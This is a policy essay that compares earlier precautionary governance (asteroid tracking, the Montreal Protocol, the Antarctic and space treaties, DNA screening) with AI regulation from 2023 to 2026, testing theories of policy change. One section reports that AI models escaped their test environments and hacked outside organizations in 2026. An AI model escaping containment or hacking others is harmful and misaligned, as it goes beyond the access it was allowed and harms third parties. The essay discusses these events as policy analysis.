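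2024 YR4 still had about a 4 percent chance of hitting the Moon until early 2026, when astronomers used the James Webb Space Telescope to rule out an impact (ESA, *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*, 2026). The agencies did not have to argue about whether the asteroid was alarming enough to report, because they had already set the reporting threshold at 1 percent. Setting a threshold in advance avoids some of the difficulty Gwern saw in warning shots, but it requires a probability that everyone can calculate in the same way.

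The response to the asteroid threat also never reached the expensive stage. In *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, Rhodes and Kemp (2024) judge international arrangements for finding and deflecting asteroids reasonably good, but see little preparation for an impact that isn't prevented. Scientists and space agencies do most of the work, so these arrangements could also suffer if a major partner such as NASA withdrew.

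### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone there, which blocks much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Nobody had measured any ozone loss, and manufacturers called the idea speculative. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed they were harmful.

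The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the ozone hole. Many consumers had already switched to other products, and manufacturers could use cheap alternatives such as pump sprays. The ban did not cover refrigeration or air conditioning, where replacing CFCs would have been much harder. Regulators had the same evidence of danger for both uses, so the cost of a substitute probably explains much of the difference.

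Progress then slowed. The industry lobbied against further limits, and DuPont cut back its research into substitutes in the early 1980s, when new rules looked unlikely. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but did not limit CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by roughly 40 percent. The public could easily picture this as a hole, especially once NASA published satellite maps.

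DuPont came out in favor of international limits on CFCs in 1986. The substitutes cost more than CFCs and would sell poorly while CFCs remained legal, contrary to the common explanation that DuPont supported limits because it already had profitable substitutes. A treaty would create a market for them and, unlike another American ban, would also bind DuPont's foreign competitors.

The Reagan administration generally disliked regulation but eventually pressed for a strong treaty. Secretary of State George Shultz found the science convincing, and a White House economic analysis found that the benefits of cutting CFCs, mostly fewer deaths from skin cancer, far exceeded the costs. This is a rare case in which cost-benefit analysis of the kind Shulman and Thornley recommend seems to have influenced a president. Mostafa Tolba, who led the United Nations Environment Programme, brokered the compromises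 between governments.

In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Scientists had not yet confirmed that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and the research flights that provided the decisive measurements were still under way. In March 1988, after a scientific panel linked CFCs to ozone loss, DuPont announced that it would stop making them.

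Advocates for action on other risks often admire the protocol's design. It started with moderate cuts that governments could tighten as the science and the substitutes improved, and governments did tighten them from 1990 onward. A fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. Governments have now phased out about 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990, and every UN member state has joined.

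The discovery of the ozone hole clearly mattered, but it was a measurement of damage over Antarctica, where almost nobody lives. Governments were able to act before millions of people had developed cancer.

### Antarctica and outer space

Seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica in the 1950s, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and Britain overlapped. In 1952 Argentine forces fired over the heads of a British party landing there. American officials also worried about Soviet bases. But scientists from 12 countries, including the Soviet Union, worked together on the continent during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, and their governments wanted that research to continue.

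Those 12 countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959. It bans military bases and nuclear explosions, and lets members inspect each other's stations at any time. It also freezes the territorial claims, so countries can keep their claims but others don't have to recognize them. In Tsebelis's terms, the seven countries with claims were potential veto players, and this clause kept them from blocking the treaty because none had to give up its claim.

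The Outer Space Treaty followed in 1967. Its members agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, build military bases on the Moon, or claim territory there. Officials already had some evidence of the danger, because in July 1962 the United States had exploded a hydrogen bomb about 400 kilometers above the Pacific, which put out streetlights in Hawaii and left radiation that disabled several satellites. In 1963 the UN General Assembly called on states to keep such weapons out of orbit.

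Neither superpower gave up much. Land-based missiles were cheaper and more accurate than bombs in orbit, and the treaty allows missiles to pass through space. The Soviet Union also tested a weapon designed to enter orbit and come down before completing a circuit. American officials decided that this did not break the treaty, so the ban still allowed a weapon that one side wanted. The Baruch Plan, by contrast, dealt with bombs the United States already had and the Soviet Union was trying to build.

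Later negotiations show how much the timing helped. The Antarctic Treaty did not cover mining, and when governments wrote rules for it in 1988, Australia and France refused to accept them. In 1991 the treaty's members banned mining instead, while it was still unprofitable. The Moon Agreement of 1979 calls for countries to share the benefits of lunar resources, but fewer than 20 countries have joined it, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them.

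| Question | Asteroids | Ozone layer | Antarctica and outer space |
|---|---|---|---|
| What started the change? | A scientific theory, then the impacts on Jupiter | A scientific hypothesis, then measured ozone loss | Joint research in Antarctica, and fear that the arms race would spread |
| Who decided? | Congress set targets, and NASA decided how much to request | National governments, with DuPont's support | A small group of governments, above all the superpowers |
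| What blocked it? | Lack of money and of an office that treated it as a priority | Manufacturers, and doubts about the science | Territorial claims and distrust between the superpowers |
| Where did effort do most? | In one House committee and inside NASA | In research, and in winning over officials and producers | In diplomacy before anyone had much to lose |
| What stood in for a disaster? | A visible impact on another planet | A measurement, with cheap substitutes for some uses | Low stakes |

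### A cheap measure that stalled

Scientists can order custom DNA online, and some sequences would help someone build a dangerous virus. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with a list of dangerous organisms and checks whether the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA. Some screening software is free, but staff still have to investigate suspicious orders.

Several large DNA synthesis companies formed a consortium in 2009 and promised to screen orders. The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. In 2017 it emerged that Canadian researchers had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. Several years later, researchers at MIT tested the safeguards by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 of them shipped the order. Both experiments demonstrated the danger without harming anyone,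 but neither led to a law requiring every company to screen.

The United States has no general requirement to screen orders for synthetic DNA, but a 2024 White House framework made buying only from companies that screen a condition of federal research funding. In May 2025, before the condition took full effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, nevertheless called for an enforceable version. Members of Congress have proposed a general requirement since 2023. Britain has voluntary guidance. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a law that includes compulsory checks, but the European Parliament and national governments have to approve it.

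This delay may have more to do with unclear responsibility within government than with cost or military rivalry, which can't explain much of it. A company that skips screening saves a little money and can deliver faster, which gives careful companies a reason to want a rule for everyone. NASA could treat asteroid tracking as part of its work, but DNA synthesis involves health, commerce, research funding and security, and no US agency has clear authority over all the companies. Biological experiments are also harder to picture than a comet hitting Jupiter. Advocates might achieve more by getting one agency a mandate and a budget than by demonstrating the danger again.

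### A law that few people noticed

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 passed without a mass campaign or much news coverage. Senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, introduced it that June. Covid-19 had probably made the subject seem more respectable, but the Act also covers dangers that had harmed few or no people, such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and advanced AI.

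A few senators, their staff and the negotiators of the annual defense bill did the decisive work on the Act, which was included in that bill. The main obstacle was probably limited time, which joining the bill helped to overcome. Organized opponents had little to fight because the Act does not stop companies from building anything. It requires officials to repeat their risk assessment every ten years and to plan how to keep the population alive.

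Success of this kind is good evidence that a small group can get provisions on existential risk into law. It gives little reason to think the same group could restrict a profitable industry, because lobbyists would oppose the restriction as soon as they noticed it.

### How far the successes carry over

People remember these cases because governments acted, so the cases can't show how often governments act in time. They are more useful for identifying the conditions under which precaution is possible. *How to save the world*, by Kinninmont, Miotto and colleagues, lists five obstacles to action on existential risks: rivalry between states, vested interests, short-term thinking, limited bureaucracies, and denial. Asteroid defense mainly faced short-term thinking and limited bureaucracies. Ozone negotiators faced vested interests and some denial, and negotiators of the Antarctic and space treaties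 faced rivalry between states. None of these successes required governments to overcome all five obstacles at full strength.

High costs are the clearest limit on precaution. The spray can ban and the long delay over refrigerators suggest that a government will act on uncertain evidence if people can easily do without the product. Advocates can sometimes use this by making the safer option cheaper or by starting with the uses that are easiest to replace. That works less well when the danger comes from the quality customers are paying for. A refrigerator cools food equally well with a different gas, but making an AI model less capable for safety's sake also makes it less useful to customers.

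Disputed evidence does not always prevent governments from taking precautions. The US government searched for asteroids and banned most CFC spray cans before anyone had observed mass harm from either danger. But in both cases further research could settle the dispute, because astronomers could calculate orbits and chemists could measure ozone. Rhodes and Kemp propose "tail risk treaties," under which countries would agree in advance to do much more once a specified warning sign appears. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments similarly tightened limits as evidence accumulated. For AI or engineered pandemics, the hard part would be choosing a warning sign that experts on all sides accept and that appears early enough for governments to respond.

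Rivals who gain by breaking an agreement are the most serious problem. A country that would save $100 million a year by ignoring the limits on CFCs is better off joining the agreement if its members would otherwise refuse $150 million of the country's exports. The threat works because the members are important customers and the benefit of cheating is only money. Losing some exports would not deter a country that expected cheating to give it a decisive military advantage.

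The Antarctic and space treaties suggest acting before that expectation takes hold. It is too late to do this for AI in general, because companies already earn billions from it and armies already use it. A better candidate is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, which might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked toward creating mirror bacteria, warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should make them. No company sells them and no army has them, so a ban now would cause very little economic or military loss. If governments fail to adopt one, it will be hard to explain the failure by such losses or by competition with a rival.

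## What AI policy from 2023 to 2026 shows

Unlike mirror bacteria, AI already had rich companies and millions of users when governments began trying to regulate the most powerful models in 2023. Governments' record since then can help test whether shocks, persuaded officials, voters, security fears or the companies themselves change policy.

### The window that ChatGPT opened

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it had about 100 million users within two months. Its release worked like a focusing event, even though it was not a disaster, because officials and the public learned at the same time what AI could do.

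In 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to tell the government about their safety tests. In November, the United States, China and 26 other countries met at Bletchley Park in England and signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm."

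Most of this was easy to undo. The declaration was not binding, and President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. The European Union's AI Act lasted better. The European Commission had proposed it in April 2021, so legislators already had a bill to which they could add detailed rules for models like the one behind ChatGPT. Kingdon and Friedman would both expect a proposal already in circulation to do well.

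The Commission could not enforce those rules until August 2, 2026, about three years and eight months after ChatGPT came out. It can now inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

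| Date | Event | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park summit | Declaration is not binding |
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 | Never became law |
| September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| June 2026 | US executive order on early access to models, and export controls on two Anthropic models | Models back since July 1, details of the access scheme still secret |
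| July 2026 | Illinois's governor signs SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| July 2026 | More than 1,100 AI company employees sign the "Pacing the Frontier" letter | No binding limit on the pace of development |
| August 2026 | EU enforcement powers begin | First formal investigations reportedly planned |
| September 2026 | US–China incident channel, and a White House accord with six companies | Both agreed, and the accord is voluntary |
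| November 2026 | Amodei proposes a US law, and Britain's prime minister calls for an international agreement | Proposals only |

### How a company's promise becomes a law

Some of these laws came about in a way that the models described so far don't cover. AI companies adopted safety commitments voluntarily, and legislators later made some of them compulsory. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, compares this to aviation, where today's strict rules grew out of decades of industry practice. The process has four steps:

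1. A company writes its own safety policy.
2. Governments and companies agree on broad goals that have no legal force.
3. Companies work out how to meet the goals, and the methods that work become best practice.
4. If too few companies follow best practice, or if it isn't good enough, legislators write it into law and may add to it.

The policies usually contain if-then commitments. A company promises that if a model gains a specific dangerous ability, the company will have certain protections in place, and will delay the model if they aren't ready. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), by Holden Karnofsky, works through the example of a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The company could release such a model only if even determined users would reliably fail to get that advice from it. It would also have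 to store the model where terrorists were very unlikely to be able to steal it.

Companies can't test for this ability directly, because that would mean asking novices to make a weapon. Instead, they use easier tests, such as written questions or laboratory tasks with a harmless microbe. A model that does badly on these tests is probably not dangerous yet, but a good score is harder to interpret.

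The if-then form appeals to people who disagree about how soon AI will be dangerous. Those who expect dangerous models next year can expect the protections then too, while those who think such models will never exist are agreeing to little more than some tests. Stix and Maas would call this an incompletely theorized agreement.

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives one reason rivals copy each other. Amodei asks new employees who say they chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This account serves Amodei's interests, since it implies that Anthropic makes the whole industry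 safer.

In this model, companies start the change and legislators complete it. Competition is the main obstacle, because a careful company can lose business to a careless one. An advocate would do the most good by working inside a company or helping to write the standards it adopts.

The table sets out what each explanation predicts.

| What moves policy | Trigger | Who decides | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
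| Shocks | A sudden event that alarms people | Officials in a hurry | Proposals somebody had ready |
| Persuaded officials | Briefings and expert advice | Politicians who accept the danger | Measures against the worst outcomes |
| Voters | An issue that could cost politicians their seats | Elected politicians, in public | Protection from harms that voters notice |
| Security fears | An ability that an enemy could use | The president and security agencies | Emergency powers, secrecy and control of access |
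| Company commitments | A practice that has spread through the industry | Legislators, with some companies' support | Roughly what leading companies already do |

### The veto of SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of advanced models to give the state attorney general their safety plans and to be able to switch off the models they controlled. The attorney general could have held developers liable if a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

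The theory of shocks predicts that such a bill would fail, because there had been no AI disaster. The theory of company commitments also predicts failure, because no leading company had volunteered to accept that liability. If persuasion determines policy, the bill should have passed as long as the people deciding on it believed in the danger. Electoral pressure would have saved it only if voters cared enough to punish a veto. Security fears should have had little effect, because a state government has no army and no rival power to worry about.

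The state Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, and the Assembly also passed it easily. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. California's legislature has not overridden a veto in more than four decades, so in Tsebelis's terms the governor was the decisive veto player.

Newsom's veto message is the best evidence about persuasion. Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur," and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He may have been trying to make the veto easier to accept. But if he was sincere, his veto shows that an official can accept the danger and still block the bill, which is a problem for any plan that relies mainly on briefing officials.

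Newsom objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public a false sense of security if smaller ones were just as dangerous. That objection can't fully explain his veto, because SB 53, which he signed a year later, also applies only to models trained with a huge amount of computing power and reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

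A difference in cost explains the two decisions better. Newsom said California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warned against curtailing innovation. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that several organizations, including the Chamber of Commerce, had urged a veto. After the veto, CalChamber, the state chamber, thanked the governor and said the bill would have put California's place as the global hub of innovation at tremendous risk.

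Supporters of the bill said the public was on their side. After the veto, Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, issued a press release titled *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024). Newsom could not run for a third term as governor, and there is little sign that the veto hurt him, which is unsurprising for an issue with such low salience.

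### SB 53 and the laws that followed

On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced a group of academics who would advise California on regulating AI. Their June 2025 report recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Wiener revised his new bill, SB 53, to follow much of this advice. Anthropic endorsed it in early September, and Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

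| Requirement | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to switch the model off | Yes | No | No |

No disaster or election explains why California acted in 2025. The theory of company commitments explains the content of its law, SB 53, well. The law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, and most leading developers already had one. GovAI agrees that the companies' policies served as a foundation for regulation.

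Expert advice probably mattered too, because the report gave Newsom a respectable reason to support a bill on the same subject as the one he had vetoed. Advocates who worried about extreme risks also kept some of what they wanted, since SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A bill written to please voters would more likely have been about jobs or children.

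The failure of SB 1047 may have helped a later disclosure law pass, because that law looked moderate after a year of argument over liability and shutdown switches. This would be a case of a radical proposal moving the Overton window, but the same facts fit a more ordinary explanation, that Wiener removed whatever the governor and the industry disliked.

California also needed Congress not to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on them from a budget bill. New York and Illinois then passed laws of their own. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York will fine companies up to $1 million for a first violation. The Illinois law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

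### Should companies set the terms?

Legislators who copy companies' own policies let the companies decide how strict the law will be. Under SB 53, a company writes its own framework, so a company that promises little can comply easily. It can also change the framework later if it publishes the new version and explains the change within 30 days.

An article from OMFIF (2023), a think tank on central banking, explained why companies might weaken their promises. If Company A needs two years to make its system safe but believes that Company B is only two months behind, Company A will be tempted to break its promise and go ahead. Both Anthropic and the group that helped develop these policies had included an exception for such cases.

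In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticizes the company for abandoning many earlier commitments, including its promise not to move ahead if that would be dangerous. Anthropic argued that, given the competition, keeping this commitment blindly would not make the world safer.

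Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, led the revision and argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that some of the old commitments had become impossible to keep. The next level of protection would probably have required defending models against theft by foreign governments. Anthropic's leaders thought it reasonably likely that the company would need that protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve it in time without pausing development, possibly for years, and opposed pausing while competitors continued.

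He also describes a "grey zone" that would cause problems for a law based on if-then commitments. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on stronger protections because it could no longer argue convincingly that its models gave little help to people making weapons. More than nine months later, despite a randomized trial and much other work, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A regulator would face the same uncertainty, and a company that wanted to keep selling its model could challenge any decision in court.

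Even the best current practice may be too weak a model for others. SaferAI, which rates how well AI companies manage risk, gives its highest score, 35 percent, to Anthropic. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites this rating and adds that a company would score only 59 percent if it adopted all of its competitors' best practices.

Karnofsky replies that the commitments were supposed to be a floor. Legislators could start from what companies already did and demand more if political support for safety was strong, but if support was weak, voluntary policies might be the best anyone could get. He also says the old policy made Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with weapons, because it forced many busy teams to work on the same goal.

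Later laws give this reply some support. Legislators in New York and Illinois built on California's law and went further. New York cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, and Illinois added audits. These laws also apply to companies that would otherwise have promised nothing. But the additions so far concern only reporting and checking. None of them limits how quickly a company can build a more powerful model, and Anthropic found its promise to limit this the hardest to keep.

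### The federal action of June 2026

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again 19 days later. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes these events.

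The theory of security fears predicts most of this. Under the theory, the trigger is an ability that enemies could use, and governments had been worried since the spring about how well Anthropic's models could hack. The theory also predicts that the president and his officials will decide without waiting for Congress, as they did, and that the measures will be unusual, fast and secret. In November the administration was still refusing to release information about its access framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

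The other explanations fit the events less well. A law driven by company commitments would have resembled SB 53, but no company had offered to withdraw a model on a government order. Voters had not demanded a withdrawal, and politicians who wanted credit from them would have published the details. The crisis model has some support, because export controls were already available. But nobody had designed them for this purpose, and a new AI model alarmed officials before any large disaster had occurred.

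Persuasion is harder to judge because nobody outside the government knows which arguments convinced officials. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* says that another Anthropic model, Fable 5, brought a brief period of attention around this time, but the G7 ministerial declaration covered cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction but not loss of control.

A personal feud could also explain why one company got the harshest treatment. Basu (2026) calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. If Trump's officials acted partly out of hostility, the episode is weaker evidence about security policy than it seems.

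The episode is encouraging for people concerned with existential risk because the government took a powerful model off the market in a single day, which many people had thought politically impossible. It is also worrying because the government acted without a published standard. Companies could not know in advance what would get a model withdrawn, and the public could not know why officials let this one return.

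### The response to the autumn incidents

On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Over the next two months, news emerged that AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their test environments and hacked other organizations. On September 26, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the companies and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Three days later, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned that month and warned that AI could cause human extinction. The head of OpenAI's safety reports also quit.

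This is the closest thing so far to the warning shot many advocates had been waiting for. The theory of shocks predicts that officials will quickly adopt proposals that were previously too radical. If security fears dominate, governments should tighten their own control and look for ways to avoid a clash with rivals. If electoral pressure drives policy, new laws should follow the November midterms and target harms that voters have noticed. If advocates' earlier briefings matter, the officials they briefed should push for strict limits. The theory of company commitments predicts new promises from the industry, and perhaps a later law based on them.

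Governments did act within days of the news. On September 25, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House referred to a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using the term Trump prefers, while the Chinese government referred to an "AI Dialogue."

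Like the early warning treaty after Chernobyl, the incident channel requires very little of each side and does not make an accident less likely. But it might prevent a war if one country's runaway AI attacked the other's computers and the attack looked deliberate.

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with Trump at the White House. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing," including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding," while *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said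 the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei signed but told reporters the accord was only "a start."

So the first American response followed the theory of company commitments. Amodei had also already proposed outside evaluation, in a plan published that fall that asked companies to give independent evaluators employee-level access. This fits Friedman's model of governments adopting ideas that are already available, except that the proposal came from a company and the government adopted it in a voluntary form.

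European officials could use the AI Act. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. This is better than some advocates expected. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* had warned that the act might lead to no meaningful penalties, as it says happened with the EU's social media rules. But the investigations may not lead to penalties either, and some lawyers argue that the act's exemption for research covers the tests in which the models escaped.

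### The calls for a slowdown

On November 30, Amodei proposed that the accord's voluntary approach give way to a law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists the main elements:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they started training a leading model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine each model, and the government could block its release, its training or its internal use.
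- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A "speed limit" would stop AI from improving itself without people, for example through a waiting period before a much stronger model could help to build the next one.
- The government would moderate how fast AI advances across the whole industry.

Anthropic had already started doing some of this. It now waits 14 days before using a new model for research to make AI more capable, and it delayed training its next model from November to January. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous AI by a median of two to three days. A company acting alone gives up a lot for very little extra time. Amodei agrees, and argues that one defecting company is enough to put the public at risk.

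The proposal would go much further than SB 53, because it would let the government stop a model before anyone outside the company had used it. It is also a clear case of a regulated company trying to write its own regulations. Sacks called it "regulatory capture," meaning that Anthropic would use the rules to hold back its competitors. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic. Sacks's accusation is plausible for testing rules, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones, but less convincing for a limit on speed, which would hurt the leading company most.

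Congress had passed no such law by early December. Democrats take control of both houses in January, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, said AI would be a top priority. The two academics Stanton interviewed disagreed about what would follow. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expected Trump to veto any regulation and doubted that enough Republicans would join the Democrats to override him. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought Republicans had "seen the consequences of their inaction" and might cooperate.

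Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on the same day for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks. Either the autumn shocks or ControlAI's long campaign in Parliament could explain Burnham's timing, and nothing in the public record shows which does.

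### What has not happened

No binding treaty limits the development of advanced AI. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States has no federal law on the safety of the most powerful models, and no government has ordered a general pause.

Each theory can explain why nothing stronger happened, so the absence of a treaty is not evidence for any one of them. The incidents killed nobody, so they may not have been a large enough shock. Few officials had heard the case for strict limits. Voters had only just had a chance to react. Security officials feared falling behind China, and companies had not promised to stop.

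The four episodes are also too few to show which explanation is best. If five worthless explanations each had an even chance of appearing to fit any given episode, each would have a 1 in 16 chance of appearing to fit all four, and the chance that at least one did would be about 28 percent. None of the actual explanations fits all four. Company commitments explain the content of SB 53 and of the White House accord, but not the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models. Security fears explain that withdrawal but little of what happened in California.

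The episodes also influenced each other. Without SB 1047 there would probably have been no expert report and no SB 53, so counting the two bills as separate tests overstates the evidence. In the autumn of 2026, employees, incidents, campaigners and an election all pushed in roughly the same direction within about three months, which makes their effects hard to separate. Historians still disagree about what ended the 1946 talks on atomic energy, even after decades of access to American archives.

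The new Congress offers a fairer test, because people can write down their predictions before it meets. If voters drive policy, the first AI law should deal with data centers, children or jobs. A bill that mostly copies the White House accord would be evidence that company commitments shape policy. If shocks matter most, interest should fade by the summer unless another incident revives it. If security fears dominate, we should expect the Commerce Department and intelligence agencies to make the important decisions, whatever Congress does.

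## Choosing where to intervene when the models disagree

The models imply different ways for advocates to spend their time and money, and advocates have to choose now, before the new Congress shows which model is right.

### The models side by side

| Model | What starts a change | Who decides | What blocks it | Where effort does most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incrementalism | Routine revision of existing policy | Officials and agencies | The need for wide agreement | Annual budgets and rule revisions |
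| Kingdon's streams | A problem, a proposal and political conditions come together | Busy officials with formal authority | A missing stream | Work on proposals and contacts before a window |
| Punctuated equilibrium | Pressure exceeds friction, or an issue's image changes | Specialists at first, then top politicians or a new venue | Policy monopolies and scarce attention | Changing the image and the venue |
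| Interest groups | Someone organizes the people who would gain | Legislators and regulators | Small groups with a lot to lose | Finding allies who would profit from the rule |
| Advocacy coalitions | A shock, learning or a deal between coalitions | The dominant coalition | Deeply held beliefs | Building a coalition that lasts |
| Veto players | Preferences or voting rules change | Everyone whose agreement is necessary | The least willing veto player | That player, or the rules |
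| Policy feedback | An earlier law gives people a stake | Legislators, under pressure from those people | People who benefit from current policy | The design of the law |
| Expert-led precaution | Specialists identify a danger | Officials and expert bodies | Weak incentives for prevention | Research and the rules for analysis |
| Preparing for a crisis | A sudden, harmful event | Officials in a hurry | Inertia | Drafting before the event |
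| Direct persuasion | Frank briefings | Politicians and their advisers | Ignorance of the danger | Meetings |
| Electoral pressure | Voters who care strongly | Politicians who want to keep their seats | Low salience and opponents' money | Close races and primaries |
| Securitization | Great powers agree that everyone is in danger | National leaders and security advisers | Fear of a rival | Security officials and talks between rivals |
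| Company commitments | A practice spreads through an industry | Legislators, with some companies' support | Competition | Work inside companies and on standards |

Starting with the column on obstacles helps, because some of the disagreement disappears once an advocate knows what is blocking a particular measure. Compulsory screening of DNA orders seems to have no agency in charge of it, so another briefing on the danger would probably do little. SB 1047 had large majorities in both chambers and lacked only the governor's signature. A ban on superintelligence faces most of the obstacles in the table, and the models' advice still conflicts for a measure like that.

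### Wait or press now

Someone who follows the Friedman model saves radical proposals for a crisis, while ControlAI briefs politicians as soon as they agree to meet. Waiting is risky partly because people often can't tell whether a window for policy change is open. In early 2025, readers of *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change* disagreed about whether the upheaval in federal agencies under the new Trump administration had opened one. One reader called it an amazing opportunity because incoming officials had vague aims and needed specific programs. Others replied that the remaining staff were keeping a low profile and that the administration would hardly consider even minimal AI rules.

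Official interest can also fall quickly. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* cites the international summits as an example. Britain hosted an "AI Safety Summit" in November 2023, but by early 2025 the series had become the "AI Action Summit" in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance said, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety."

*Preparing for a warning shot* suggests that people commit to a response before they know what the alarming event will be, since panic and self-interest will affect their judgment afterward. The essay quotes Amodei as saying that much stronger action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today." After the incidents of 2026, Amodei proposed a law that would let the government block training. His earlier statement may not have caused the proposal, but it made his change of position easier to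 explain.

### Would a usable window come first?

Whether to wait depends on how often windows open and how much time is left. Let w be the number of usable windows per year, when a good law could pass, and h the yearly rate of catastrophe. If both arrive at random at steady rates, a window comes before a catastrophe with probability w/(w+h). With w at 0.2 and h at 0.05, that probability is 0.8.

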